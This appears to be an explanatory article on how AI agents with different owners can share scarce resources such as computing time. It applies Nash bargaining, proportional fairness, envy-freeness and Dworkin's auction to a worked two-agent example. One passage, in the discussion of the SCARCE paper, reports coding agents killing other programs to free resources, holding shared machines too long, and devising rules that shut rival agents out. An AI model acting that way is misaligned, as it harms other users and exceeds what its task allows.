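# Fair and Nash-optimal allocation of resources among different AI agents in a market

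## AI agents, scarce resources and the rules of a market

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its owner. When agents with different owners want the same limited resource, a rule or chance determines how much each gets. Economists have studied this problem among people and firms since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in bargaining theory and market design. They judge a division by several tests of fairness and by whether it is Nash-optimal, meaning that it maximises the product of everyone's gains. AI agents now do some of the buying, bidding and haggling, and it is an open question how closely the divisions they reach meet these standards.

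### What agents compete for

When the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body to look after a payment standard for AI agents, one member, Raj Parekh of the Monad Foundation, said agents already buy travel, stock for shops, paid online services and computing time. Parekh works on payments and has an interest in the list being long, but these are all ordinary purchases. Some are also scarce. A particular hotel room can go to only one buyer on a given night, and computing time has been in short supply for much of 2026.

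Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. Capacity is tightest for agents, because they tend to give models very long inputs. Epoch AI estimates that chips able to produce 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests could produce only 500 million when each request contains 128,000 tokens of input. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a later and higher figure for capacity growth, 4.6-fold in a year for agents' work, but this is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

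Scarce capacity can still sit idle. In December 2026, Gilad Elyashar of the software company ScaleOps said that the shortage had spread to ordinary processors and memory while capacity that customers had paid for went unused (Stevens, 2026, *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*). Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described start-ups quietly trying to offload rented machines. A software vendor and brokers are not neutral sources, but if they are even partly right, the problem is who holds the capacity as well as how much of it exists.

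The rules now used to ration computing time are crude. In late March 2026 heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models began to hit their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and the company told subscribers that sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours. Lennart Heim, who researches computing supply, told Scientific American, in *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, that he thought AI companies preferred such limits to higher prices because everybody then gets some access. Engineers at Amazon's cloud division queued for days for processors that had once taken hours to get, according to *Agentic AI新趋势*, 董's Chinese account of American press reports. Amazon replied that it still met the vast majority of demand. Usage limits treat everyone on the same plan alike and queues serve whoever asked first, so neither takes account of what the computing time is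 worth to the party that gets it.

Without a good rule for sharing resources, AI agents can cause worse problems than delay. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which coding agents kept shared files or machines locked for too long, or killed another program to free a resource. In the paper's own experiment, several coding agents, each with its own task, private deadline and budget of credits, had to share one machine for running programs. Before each turn, the agents stated how long they wanted the machine and what they would bid, could message one another privately, and then voted on the order. The experiment did not count negotiating time against the deadline, because agents sometimes avoid negotiating when it counts. When they avoid it, the scheduler uses its default order, which can leave an agent without machine time because the scheduler has no information about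 who needs what. The agents in the experiment invented informal rules of their own, some of which shut other agents out.

### Standards for tools, payment and identity

Developers have already agreed on much of the technical infrastructure for agent commerce. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is now the standard way to connect agents to outside tools, data and applications (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). MCP's largest revision, in July 2026, made it easier to run at scale and tightened authorisation.

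The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase started x402, a payment standard that 40 organisations, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, now back through the Linux Foundation. When an agent asks a server for something that costs money, the server replies with its terms. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server provides the goods once a third party has verified and settled the payment. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft identity standard on the Ethereum blockchain, defines three public registries: one for who an agent is, one for feedback from its clients and one for independent checks of its work. It explicitly excludes payment.

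Suppose that two agents, both with money and clean records, reach the same server through MCP, and the server has one unit left. None of these standards determines which agent gets it. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of how trading rules have changed, lists the questions that each standard covers and marks the question of who gets a resource that many agents want as "Not yet answered". Aldridge is affiliated with a company that designs trading systems and offers a matching method for this problem, so the claim calls for some caution, but the standards themselves support it.

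*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined five agent standards, including MCP and ERC-8004, for ways a group of agents could govern itself. It excluded resource allocation, which it treated as a result of governance rather than a part of it. But it found that none of the five gives agents a way to vote or otherwise combine their preferences, and any rule that allocates resources according to what agents want must combine those preferences somehow. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, one of the five, allows extensions that could carry such a rule, but nobody had proposed one.

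Retail standards stop at about the same point. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets agents check out at online shops, a request for a product that has run out returns an error code, according to the documentation at agenticcommerce.dev. Unless the seller has built a better way to allocate products, the default is first come, first served.

Proposals to fill the gap mostly involve auctions. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sketches a platform modelled on the auctions that place advertisements on web pages in under a tenth of a second. Agents compete for a user's task, so the platform allocates work rather than computing time or data. Auctioning scarce resources raises a further difficulty, since a high bid can reflect the owner's wealth rather than an urgent need.

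### How agents differ

Agents differ in what they need, and these differences make exchange worthwhile. A coding agent that rereads a large program at every step uses far more of a chip's memory than an agent that answers short questions, and an agent that restocks a shop may have little use for the resources allotted to either.

Agents may also differ in the goals their owners gave them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One user cares most about being near the beach, the other about public transport. What each agent would give up for the room depends on its user's preferences and the other tasks it is handling. One agent yields in exchange for virtual currency, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its user.

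Who owns the agents also matters. A transfer between two agents that work for the same company only moves resources within that company, while a transfer between rivals' agents is one owner's gain and another's loss. As Kumar and colleagues point out, most earlier research on groups of coding agents gave each group a shared goal, so fair division hardly came up.

Agents also differ in ability. They run on different models with different tools and information, and early studies suggest that more capable negotiators get their users better deals. Yang and colleagues add that an agent's abilities change with updates and experience, so any rating of them soon becomes outdated. It seems right for the division of resources to reflect needs, goals and ownership, but it is much less clear that an owner deserves more computing time because their agent negotiates better.

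### A worked example

Two agents, A and B, work for different owners. Together they have one unit of accelerator time, meaning time on the specialised chips that run AI models, and one unit of a data feed. Both resources can be split into any fractions. Agent A values the whole unit of accelerator time at 8 and the whole data feed at 2. Agent B values them at 6 and 4. Half a unit is worth half as much, and an agent's total value is the sum of its values for what it receives of each resource.

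An *allocation* specifies how much of each resource each agent gets, for example half of everything. *Utility* measures how good an allocation is for one party, by that party's own goals. If each agent gets half of everything, A's utility is 4 + 1 = 5 and B's is 3 + 2 = 5. These equal utilities do not show that the agents' owners are equally well served. Each agent's values happen to total 10, so a utility of 5 means only that the agent gets half the utility it would get from having everything.

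The equal split is wasteful because both agents can gain by trading. A's half of the data feed is worth 1 to A but 2 to B. If A exchanges it for a quarter of a unit of B's accelerator time, A loses 1 and gains 2, while B loses 1.5 and gains 2.

| Allocation | A has | B has | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | ½ accelerator time, ½ data feed | ½ accelerator time, ½ data feed | 5 | 5 |
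| After the trade | ¾ accelerator time | ¼ accelerator time, all of the data feed | 6 | 5.5 |
| Everything to A | all of both | nothing | 10 | 0 |

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* when no other allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The equal split is not Pareto efficient, since the trade makes both agents better off. The allocation after the trade is, because B could only get accelerator time back by giving up data, and A values data too little to accept any amount that B would offer. But giving everything to A is also Pareto efficient, because any change would make A worse off, so Pareto efficiency rules out waste but does not ensure fairness.

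In a market, a trade like this one has to result from a *mechanism*, the rules that turn agents' reports or bids into an allocation and sometimes payments. In a very simple mechanism, each agent names one resource. If they name different resources, each gets all of the one it named, and if they name the same one, they split all the resources equally.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. This mechanism has exactly one, in which both A and B name accelerator time and each gets 5. If B switched to the data feed, it would get all of the feed and nothing else, which is worth 4 to it. If A switched, it would get 2. Each agent, pursuing its own interest, therefore names accelerator time, and the result is the wasteful equal split.

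Real markets have fallen into costlier traps of this kind. On stock exchanges that process orders in the sequence in which they arrive, as Aldridge recounts, every trading firm has to spend on speed or lose money to a faster rival, and once all of them have spent, competition has eaten the profit. Economists proposed a change of mechanism: collect the orders that arrive within a short interval and clear them together at one price, so that a microsecond's lead is worth nothing. The traders would be as selfish as before, and they would have a different equilibrium. (Aldridge adds that the cure has its own cost, since no new price can form between one clearing and the next.)

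### Two ideas that bear Nash's name

The Nash equilibrium and the Nash optimum, both named after the mathematician John Nash, are easy to confuse. The Nash equilibrium describes what self-interested parties will do under a given set of rules. The Nash optimum is the allocation with the largest product of gains, which a fair arbiter would choose. "Nash-optimal" refers only to this allocation. In the naming game, the equilibrium is not the optimum, because an arbiter could make both agents better off.

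An arbiter can't simply impose the optimum, though, because the numbers 8, 2, 6 and 4 are private to the agents, which may misreport them if they benefit from doing so. A market designer can choose the mechanism, and the agents then settle into an equilibrium of that mechanism. The practical question is how close that equilibrium is to the Nash optimum.

An arbiter who knows the true numbers must still choose an allocation for A and B. In return for A's half of the data feed, B could give up any amount of accelerator time between an eighth and a third of a unit, and both agents would do better than under the equal split. Near the low end, A has just over 5 and B has almost 6.25. Near the high end, A has almost 6.67 and B has just over 5. All of these allocations are Pareto efficient, so the arbiter needs a further criterion to choose among them.

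## The Nash optimum: maximising the product of gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, supplied one such criterion, which is to maximise the product of gains. Nash asked how much each of two people should expect to get when both can gain by cooperating.

A gain is the utility a party gets from an agreement minus its *disagreement point*, which is what it gets without one. If A and B have utilities u and v and disagreement points c and d, the arbiter maximises (u − c)(v − d). When neither gets anything without an agreement, this is uv. With n parties, it is the product of all n gains. Economists call this product *Nash welfare*. Many take its nth root, the geometric mean, which is largest at the same allocation.

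The product is zero if any party gains nothing, and for a given total it is largest when the gains are equal, so it favours outcomes that are both large and even. In Nash's example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The best deal by Nash's criterion is for Bill to give Jack everything but the box in return for everything but the hat. Compared with not trading, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but Bill would gain 14 and Jack only 4, so the product would fall to 56.

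### The optimum for agents A and B

Assume for now that A and B both get nothing if they fail to agree. Let A have a share x of the accelerator time, and let B have the rest of it plus the whole data feed. A's utility is then 8x and B's is 6(1 − x) + 4, or 10 − 6x. Their product is 80x − 48x², which peaks at x = 5/6. A gets 6.67 and B gets 5, for a product of 33.3. The equal split has a product of 25, and the trade in the earlier table reaches 33. (Giving A some of the data feed as well only lowers the product.)

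B's utility of 5 is the same as under the equal split, so the Nash optimum is at the end of the range of trades that both agents would accept, and A gets all the benefit of trading. The Nash criterion has a reputation for fairness, but it gives this one-sided result because the disagreement point is zero, so the equal split has no special standing in the calculation.

### Why the axioms lead to a product

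Multiplying gains can seem arbitrary, and Nash did not start from it. Nash started from conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable solution should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. In the now standard wording there are four:

- *Efficiency*: the outcome is Pareto efficient.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties' situations are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Independence of scale*: multiplying all of one party's utilities by the same positive number does not change the allocation.
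- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

The third axiom follows from Nash's view of utility, in which the numbers describe choices between gambles. A values the accelerator time at 8 and everything together at 10, which means A is indifferent between getting the accelerator time for certain and an 80% chance of getting everything (with a 20% chance of nothing). If A's numbers were 80 and 100, A would make the same choices. The unit is therefore a convention, so Nash thought it should not affect who gets what.

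*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives a short version of the proof, which the example can illustrate. Dividing A's numbers by 6.67 and B's by 5 gives each agent a utility of 1 at the Nash optimum. On these scales, no allocation gives the agents more than 2 in total. If one did, a small step towards it from the optimum would raise the product above 1, because near the optimum the product and the sum rise and fall together. That is impossible, since the optimum already has the largest product.

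In a larger, imaginary problem, A and B can have any pair of utilities that total 2 or less. This problem is symmetric, so by the first two axioms each agent gets 1. The real problem has only some of these options, but it still includes the outcome in which each agent gets 1, so by the fourth axiom that outcome is still chosen. By the third axiom, the utilities can be converted back to their original scales, which gives 6.67 for A and 5 for B. The same steps work for any two parties who can reach any mixture of two possible outcomes. A and B can do this because their resources are divisible. When resources are not divisible, Nash's theory uses lotteries.

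### Proportional fairness

We can also recognise the Nash optimum without calculating a product. If we move from the optimum to any other allocation, the percentage changes in the agents' utilities add up to zero or less.

To see why, suppose the agents move only a small fraction of the way. For small changes, the percentage change in a product is the sum of the percentage changes in its factors. If that sum were positive, the small move would increase the product, which is impossible at the optimum. Conversely, suppose the percentage changes sum to zero or less for every possible move. Then after any move the agents' utilities are, on average, at most 100% of what they were. A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average, so the product can't have grown.

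For example, moving from the optimum to an allocation that gives A all the accelerator time and B the feed raises A's utility by 20% (from 6.67 to 8) and lowers B's by 20% (from 5 to 4), so the percentage changes cancel out. Moving to the equal split lowers A's utility by 25% and leaves B's unchanged. Giving A everything raises A's utility by 50% and lowers B's by 100%.

This last kind of move shows that each of the n agents must have at least 1/n of the utility it would get from everything. If one agent took everything, the other n − 1 would each lose 100% of their utility, so the agent that took it could gain at most (n − 1) × 100%, which would bring it to n times its current utility. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove the same result in *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* by shifting a little of every resource to an agent that has less than this share and showing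 that the product rises. The guarantee requires a disagreement point of zero.

Engineers call the percentage condition *proportional fairness* and use it to share capacity in communication networks. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) proved that data rates settle at a proportionally fair optimum when senders raise them in small steps and cut them by a proportion when the network is congested. This is encouraging for markets of software agents because no arbiter has to know everyone's preferences, but it assumes that the senders follow the method.

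### The sum, the minimum and the product

There are two simpler alternatives to maximising the product. The *sum rule*, which philosophers associate with utilitarianism, maximises total utility. The *max-min rule* makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible. For A and B the total is 10 + 2x, so the sum rule gives x = 1. The max-min rule sets 8x equal to 10 − 6x, which gives x = 5/7.

Now suppose A's numbers are ten times as large, 80 and 20, but A's preferences have not changed. The right-hand column of the table converts A's utility back to the original scale.

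| Rule | A's share of accelerator time | Utilities of A and B | Utilities after A's numbers rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | 8 and 4 | 10 and 0 |
| Largest minimum | 5/7 | 5.71 and 5.71 | 0.93 and 9.30 |
| Largest product | 5/6 | 6.67 and 5 | 6.67 and 5 |

The sum rule now gives A both resources, because each seems to be worth far more to A. The max-min rule gives A under 12% of the accelerator time, because A appears to need very little to reach any given level of utility. The product of gains becomes ten times as large for every allocation, so the same allocation still maximises it.

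The sum, the minimum and the Nash product all belong to one family of rules. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, describe it with a formula that raises each utility to a power p, averages the results, and takes the pth root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks allocations as the sum does. As p approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, derives the family from general principles, such as that people whom a choice does not affect should not influence it, and calls the Nash product a sensible compromise between the sum and the minimum. Moulin assumes that utilities are comparable across people. The case for the product is stronger without that assumption, because it is the only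 member of the family whose ranking of allocations stays the same when one party's utility is measured in a different unit.

AI agents in a market may report their utilities on different scales. One developer's agent may rate options out of 10, another's out of 100, and a third's in dollars saved. Observing the agents' choices cannot show how these scales compare, because changing an agent's unit does not change what it chooses. An agent would gain by inflating all its numbers under the sum rule, and by shrinking them under the max-min rule. In *Multi-Dimensional Matching*, a study that includes AI shopping agents competing for scarce stock, Aldridge (2026) proves that rescaling one agent's utilities does not change the Nash optimum. But a mechanism that only approximates the optimum may lack this property. In Aldridge's two-agent example, an earlier version of the matching method switched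 to an allocation with zero Nash welfare when one agent doubled all its numbers. The remedy was to put every report on the same scale before using it.

Nash pointed out that the problem is easier when both parties value things in the same money and can pay each other. They should then choose whatever creates the most total value and split the profit equally. If A's and B's utilities were in dollars, A would take the accelerator time, B would take the feed, and A would pay B $2, leaving each with $6. However, this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both owners, which may not be true because owners differ in wealth.

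A designer could also rescale everyone's utilities so that each agent's best possible outcome counts as 1, and then maximise the sum. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) defends this rule, known as relative utilitarianism. If an arbitrator must give a single item to one of two people, Nash's rule recommends a coin toss over giving it to either outright. But according to the standard theory of rational choice, a gamble can't be better than all its possible results, so an arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss is irrational. Peitler suggests that a coin toss appeals to us for other reasons, for instance because people like to see that they had a chance or because it restrains a biased arbitrator.

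The rescaled sum is as independent of units as the product, so that property alone is not a reason to prefer Nash's rule. But the rescaled sum can be very harsh. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, describes a case in which two players trade off utility almost one for one, except that the first can reach its best outcome while leaving the second a tiny amount. The rescaled sum chooses that outcome, while Nash's rule gives each player about half. Steinerberger compares the first player to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much out of resources that a utilitarian must give it everything, though here a very slight advantage is enough. An arbitrator who sometimes prefers a coin toss seems easier to accept than one who gives nearly everything to the party with a trivial edge, at least when the parties are different owners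 with claims of their own.

Independence of scale protects only against changes of unit. An agent can still move the Nash optimum by misreporting how much it values one resource relative to another. The optimum also depends on attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs describes a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on a tariff between 0 and 1, and the country wants it high. If both sides' utilities change in proportion to the tariff, Nash's rule sets it at 1/2. If the country is risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at 1/3. The more risk-averse side gets less, so an owner could lose resources just because their agent is cautious.

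### When one agent can walk away

So far, neither A nor B has had an alternative if the talks fail. Now suppose B has an offer from another supplier, worth 4 to B, which it will take if they do. A still has no alternative, and the resources and both agents' preferences are unchanged. B's gain is now 6 − 6x rather than 10 − 6x, and the product of gains is largest at x = 1/2. B's utility rises from 5 to 7, while A's falls from 6.67 to 4, which is less than the 5 it got under the equal split.

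Whether this is a fault depends on what the rule is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes between predicting what bargainers will agree on and advising an arbitrator on what they ought to get. It is quite plausible as a prediction that a party with an alternative does better, but this is much less attractive as a standard of fairness, since B's owner may have the offer only because it is richer or better connected. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) cites the philosopher John Rawls's objection that bargaining theory has no starting point "acceptable from a moral point of view".

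A designer who wants a fair division can choose the disagreement point. One option is to keep it at zero and treat B's offer of 4 as a floor, below which B would leave. The original optimum already gives B 5, so nothing changes. Another option is to measure gains from the equal split. The arbiter then maximises (8x − 5)(5 − 6x), which gives A 5.83 and B 5.63, so both agents benefit from trading. Aldridge similarly measures each shopping agent's gain from what it could expect if the stock were handed out at random.

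These choices lead to noticeably different results: 6.67 and 5 from zero, 5.83 and 5.63 from the equal split, and 4 and 7 if B's outside offer counts in full. A provider that promises a "Nash-optimal" market has therefore not said very much until it also states the disagreement point. (For A and B it is zero from here on, unless stated otherwise.)

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

The most controversial of Nash's axioms is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Reconsidering Conflict and Cooperation* recounts a complaint that goes back to Luce and Raiffa in the 1950s. In its example, Nash's rule gives one player 5 and the other 50, when the second player could have had as much as 100. If every outcome that gives the second player more than 50 is removed, Nash's rule still selects the same outcome. The second player then gets the most it could hope for instead of half, and it is hard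 to see how the same outcome can be the fair compromise in both cases.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that takes such changes into account. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain while the other still gets at least its disagreement utility. A and B could each get 10 at most, so each gets 5.71, as under the max-min rule. But if A's numbers rise tenfold, so does A's maximum, and the allocation stays the same. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents this rule alongside Nash's as a way for AI agents to divide a surplus.

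Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth axiom with the requirement that a party should not end up worse off when new options appear, provided those options do not raise the most the other party could get. Nash's rule breaks this axiom. Suppose two agents can each get 70% of their best outcome, or either can get 100% while the other gets nothing, and they can also mix these outcomes. Nash's rule picks 70% each. If a new option gives the first agent 50% and the second 100%, Nash's rule picks a mixture that gives the first agent about 58% and the second about 88%, so the first agent loses even though no option was removed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule leaves both at 70%.

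The difficulty on the other side is that options nobody would have chosen can change the result. Suppose the provider of the accelerator time limits B to a third of it. Without this limit, every rule below gives B less than a third, but the limit still changes the allocation under two of them.

| Rule | A and B before the limit | A and B after the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6.67 and 5 | 6.67 and 5 |
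| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5.71 and 5.71 | 7.41 and 4.44 |
| Rescaled sum | 8 and 4 | 5.33 and 6 |

The limit lowers the most B could get from 10 to 6. This weakens B's claim under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule but, strangely, helps B under the rescaled sum, because each bit of accelerator time is now a larger fraction of B's best outcome. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two parties who would settle on an outcome with every option open should also be willing to rule out the others in advance. A more practical reason to want the axiom in a computing market is that, under either of the other rules, owners can gain by arguing over limits that would otherwise be irrelevant.

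Steinerberger measured how far apart the solutions can be when each of two players' utilities runs from 0 to 1. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky are never more than about 0.37 apart. In the worst case, Nash gives the players 1/2 and 1, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each 2/3. For A and B the distance is about 0.12. The rescaled sum can be 0.71 away from both. The two best-known rules can therefore differ by a lot for one of the players, but neither produces the extreme divisions that the sum can. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not solve the problem of outside offers, though. If B can walk away with 4, it gives A 4 and B 7, as Nash does.

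*The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) weakens the axiom in response to its critics. The resulting rules allow a broader set of outcomes than Nash's does, so an arbiter must still choose among them.

### Differences in need

A rule that ignores units also ignores real differences in how much people need something. If B's owner needed both resources twice as badly, B's values would rise from 6 and 4 to 12 and 8, but the Nash optimum would not change.

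Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked 163 young men and women to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from each grapefruit or avocado. Nash's rule, with gains measured from zero, gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, so Jones gets twice as much of the vitamin. Only 2% of respondents chose this division, while 82% chose the max-min division, which gives Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each gets 800 milligrams.

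The researchers then told a second group that Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit. Again 82% chose the max-min division, which now gives Smith four more grapefruit than before to make up for his poorer metabolism. The Nash division did not change. When Smith's intake fell to 9.1 milligrams per fruit, only 38% still equalised the two men's intake.

In another version, the same numbers described tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and Smith up to 50 cents for either fruit. Support for the max-min division fell to 28%, and 35% now gave Jones all the grapefruit. The sum rule and a competitive market also lead to that division, so its popularity doesn't clearly support Nash's rule. A further 24% chose the division that Nash's rule gives when it starts from the equal split. The answers show that people treat needs and tastes differently even when the numbers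 are identical. Nash's rule can't make this distinction, and neither can any other rule that uses only the numbers.

The objection is therefore sound where needs are measurable on a common scale. If a provider can verify that one agent schedules operations for a hospital and another generates advertisements, it would be wrong to discard that information to satisfy an axiom. Moulin similarly distinguishes the amount of a vitamin that someone needs, which is largely an objective fact, from their taste for a certain piece of cake, which is not measurable on any common scale. Most of what agents report in a market is more like the taste for cake. A provider that sees only an agent's claim to be desperate cannot check it, and if a rule rewarded such claims, every agent would soon make them. Where the provider has good evidence of need, it can give some owners more weight in the product, which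 keeps the decision about whose needs count for more separate from the numbers that agents report.

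## Tests of fairness: envy, equal shares and the worst-off agent

An owner whose agent does poorly at the Nash optimum may not care that the result follows from axioms. Anyone can apply simpler tests of fairness to an allocation without knowing what rule produced it.

An allocation is *envy-free* when no agent would prefer another agent's bundle to its own. Formally, uᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Xⱼ) for every pair of agents i and j, where uᵢ(Xⱼ) is the value agent i puts on agent j's bundle. The *Editors' Note* to an essay by the economist Hal Varian credits the idea to Varian and fellow economist Duncan Foley.

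An allocation is *proportional* when each agent values its own bundle at least as much as an equal share of everything. A and B each value everything at 10, so each needs a utility of at least 5. An allocation is *max-min fair* if no other allocation gives its worst-off agent a higher utility.

The table applies these tests to the equal split and to the allocations that the sum, max-min and Nash rules choose.

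| Allocation | A's value for its own bundle and for B's | B's value for its own bundle and for A's | Envy-free? | Proportional? | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Largest sum | 8 and 2 | 4 and 6 | No | No | 4 |
| Largest minimum | 5.71 and 4.29 | 5.71 and 4.29 | Yes | Yes | 5.71 |
| Largest product (Nash) | 6.67 and 3.33 | 5 and 5 | Yes | Yes | 5 |

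Under the sum rule, B envies A because B values A's accelerator time at 6 and its own data feed at only 4. At the Nash optimum, A gets five-sixths of the accelerator time. B values that share at 5, the same as its own bundle, so it is indifferent between the two. If A had any more, B would envy A.

When B has the whole feed, neither agent envies the other as long as A has between 5/8 and 5/6 of the accelerator time. Both agents would accept these same allocations in exchange for the equal split, so here the envy test narrows the arbiter's choice no further than voluntary trade does. The test also permits waste, since the equal split is wasteful but passes.

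With divisible resources, additive values and a disagreement point of zero, the Nash optimum is envy-free for any number of agents, but it may not be with other disagreement points. For example, when B's outside offer of 4 counted in full, A received half the accelerator time, which it valued at 4, but it would have valued B's bundle at 6.

### How the tests are related

Envy-freeness implies proportionality if the agents' values are additive and nothing is left over. An agent that envies nobody values its own bundle at least as much as any of the n bundles. The values it gives the bundles add up to its value for the whole, so its own bundle is worth at least 1/n of the whole to that agent.

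Both conditions matter, because an allocation can be free of envy and still leave every agent worse off than an equal split would. If the provider threw all the resources away, no agent would envy another, but none would have a fair share. Or suppose two agents can use accelerator time only together with an equal amount of data. If one has all the accelerator time and the other has all the data, neither would gain by swapping, so there is no envy. But neither can use what it has, and each would do far better with half of everything.

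For two agents with additive values, proportionality also implies envy-freeness, because an agent who values its own bundle at half the total or more can't value the other bundle more highly. The implication fails with three agents. Suppose a third agent, C, wants only the data feed and values it at 10. The max-min allocation then gives A 58% of the accelerator time, C 47% of the feed and B the rest, so that each has a utility of 4.65. That is over a third of 10, so the allocation is proportional. But C envies B, because B's 53% of the feed would be worth 5.35 to C.

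A max-min fair allocation can therefore leave envy even when all the agents assign the same total value to the resources. But it is proportional in that case, since an equal split already gives everyone a proportional share and the max-min rule can only raise the lowest utility. When agents use different scales, proportionality is no longer guaranteed. After A's numbers rose tenfold, the max-min rule left A with less than a tenth of the utility it would get from having everything.

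Max-min fairness compares one agent's utility with another's. Envy-freeness and proportionality compare only an agent's own values with each other, so multiplying all of an agent's values by ten does not change whether an allocation passes either test. Many philosophers and economists distrust comparisons of utility between people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Rawls, who argued that inequalities must benefit the worst-off, avoided comparing utilities by comparing people's shares of things everyone wants, such as income and wealth. But this requires combining different goods into one index, and Rawls admitted to relying on intuition for that. A provider comparing what A and B hold would likewise have to decide how much accelerator time a data feed is worth.

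Max-min fairness also gives absolute priority to the worst-off, however little they gain and however much everyone else loses. In the encyclopedia's example, it prefers a world where everyone has $366 a year to one where a single person has $365 and everybody else has $80,000. Rawls defended the max-min rule partly by arguing that the alternatives can have outcomes that people could hardly accept. That argument is serious when applied to the basic structure of a society, but it seems much weaker when the worst outcome is an agent waiting until tomorrow for a chip.

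### Dworkin's auction and insurance

In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to compare what people hold without using an index or comparing their utility. He started from the premise that a society treats its members as equals when it devotes an equal share of resources to each person's life.

Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) explain that the obvious alternative, making everyone equally satisfied, would give much more to people with expensive tastes, regardless of what others have to give up. The max-min rule has the same problem. Suppose B's owner becomes harder to please, so that B's values fall by half, to 3 and 2. The max-min rule then raises B's share of the accelerator time from 29% to 55%, and A, whose values haven't changed, now envies B. Nash's rule would leave the allocation unchanged.

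Dworkin's second premise is that an equal division must pass the envy test. In his thought experiment, castaways on an uninhabited island with plenty of natural resources agree that nobody should prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Dworkin thought passing the test was necessary but not sufficient, because some divisions that pass it still seem unfair.

The third premise is that the right way to choose among them is an auction in which everyone has the same number of tokens. The auctioneer divides the resources into lots, sets a price for each, and adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer. Nobody envies anyone else at the end, because anyone who preferred another bundle could have bid for it. The price of a lot depends on how much other people want it, so each person's bundle reflects what the others give up as well as what its holder likes. In Pomona College's example,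 a tiny flat in Manhattan and a large ranch in Wyoming could be equal shares.

Equal shares in this sense can leave participants with very unequal utilities. If A, B and C took part in such an auction, C would get 83% of the data feed and a utility of 8.33, while B's utility would be 3.33. B would not envy C, because C's bundle is also worth 3.33 to B. C does well because it wants something that the others value less than accelerator time. Dworkin would not see this as unfair, and for commercial agents that seems right. Making utilities more equal would mean taking data from C, which needs nothing else, because the other two have more expensive requirements.

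The castaways then leave the auction and start to farm, and soon some envy others. Dworkin's fourth premise is that people should bear the results of their choices but not of bad luck they could do nothing about. If two people with equal resources make the same bet and one loses, the loser has no complaint. Dworkin called luck in such chosen gambles *option luck*, and luck in risks that nobody chose to run, such as an unforeseeable illness, *brute luck*. Insurance connects the two, because people who could insure against a loss but don't are choosing to gamble.

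Nobody can insure against a disability they already have, so in the last step Dworkin asked how much cover the average person would buy if everyone faced the same known chance of a disability. The state then collects those premiums through taxes and pays the benefits to people who have the disability. This allows for differences in need without measuring anyone's utility.

There are good objections to this last step. Pomona College's notes point out that people who never had the chance to buy a policy have not taken a gamble, and that the average policy might not cover a disabled person's basic needs. Williams and Otsuka, in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, disagree about a deeper problem. Otsuka argues that insurance often compensates for only part of a loss, so someone who buys the best affordable policy and then goes blind will still envy people who can see. If equality means that no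 one envies anyone else, it would require enormous transfers to people whom no sum could fully compensate.

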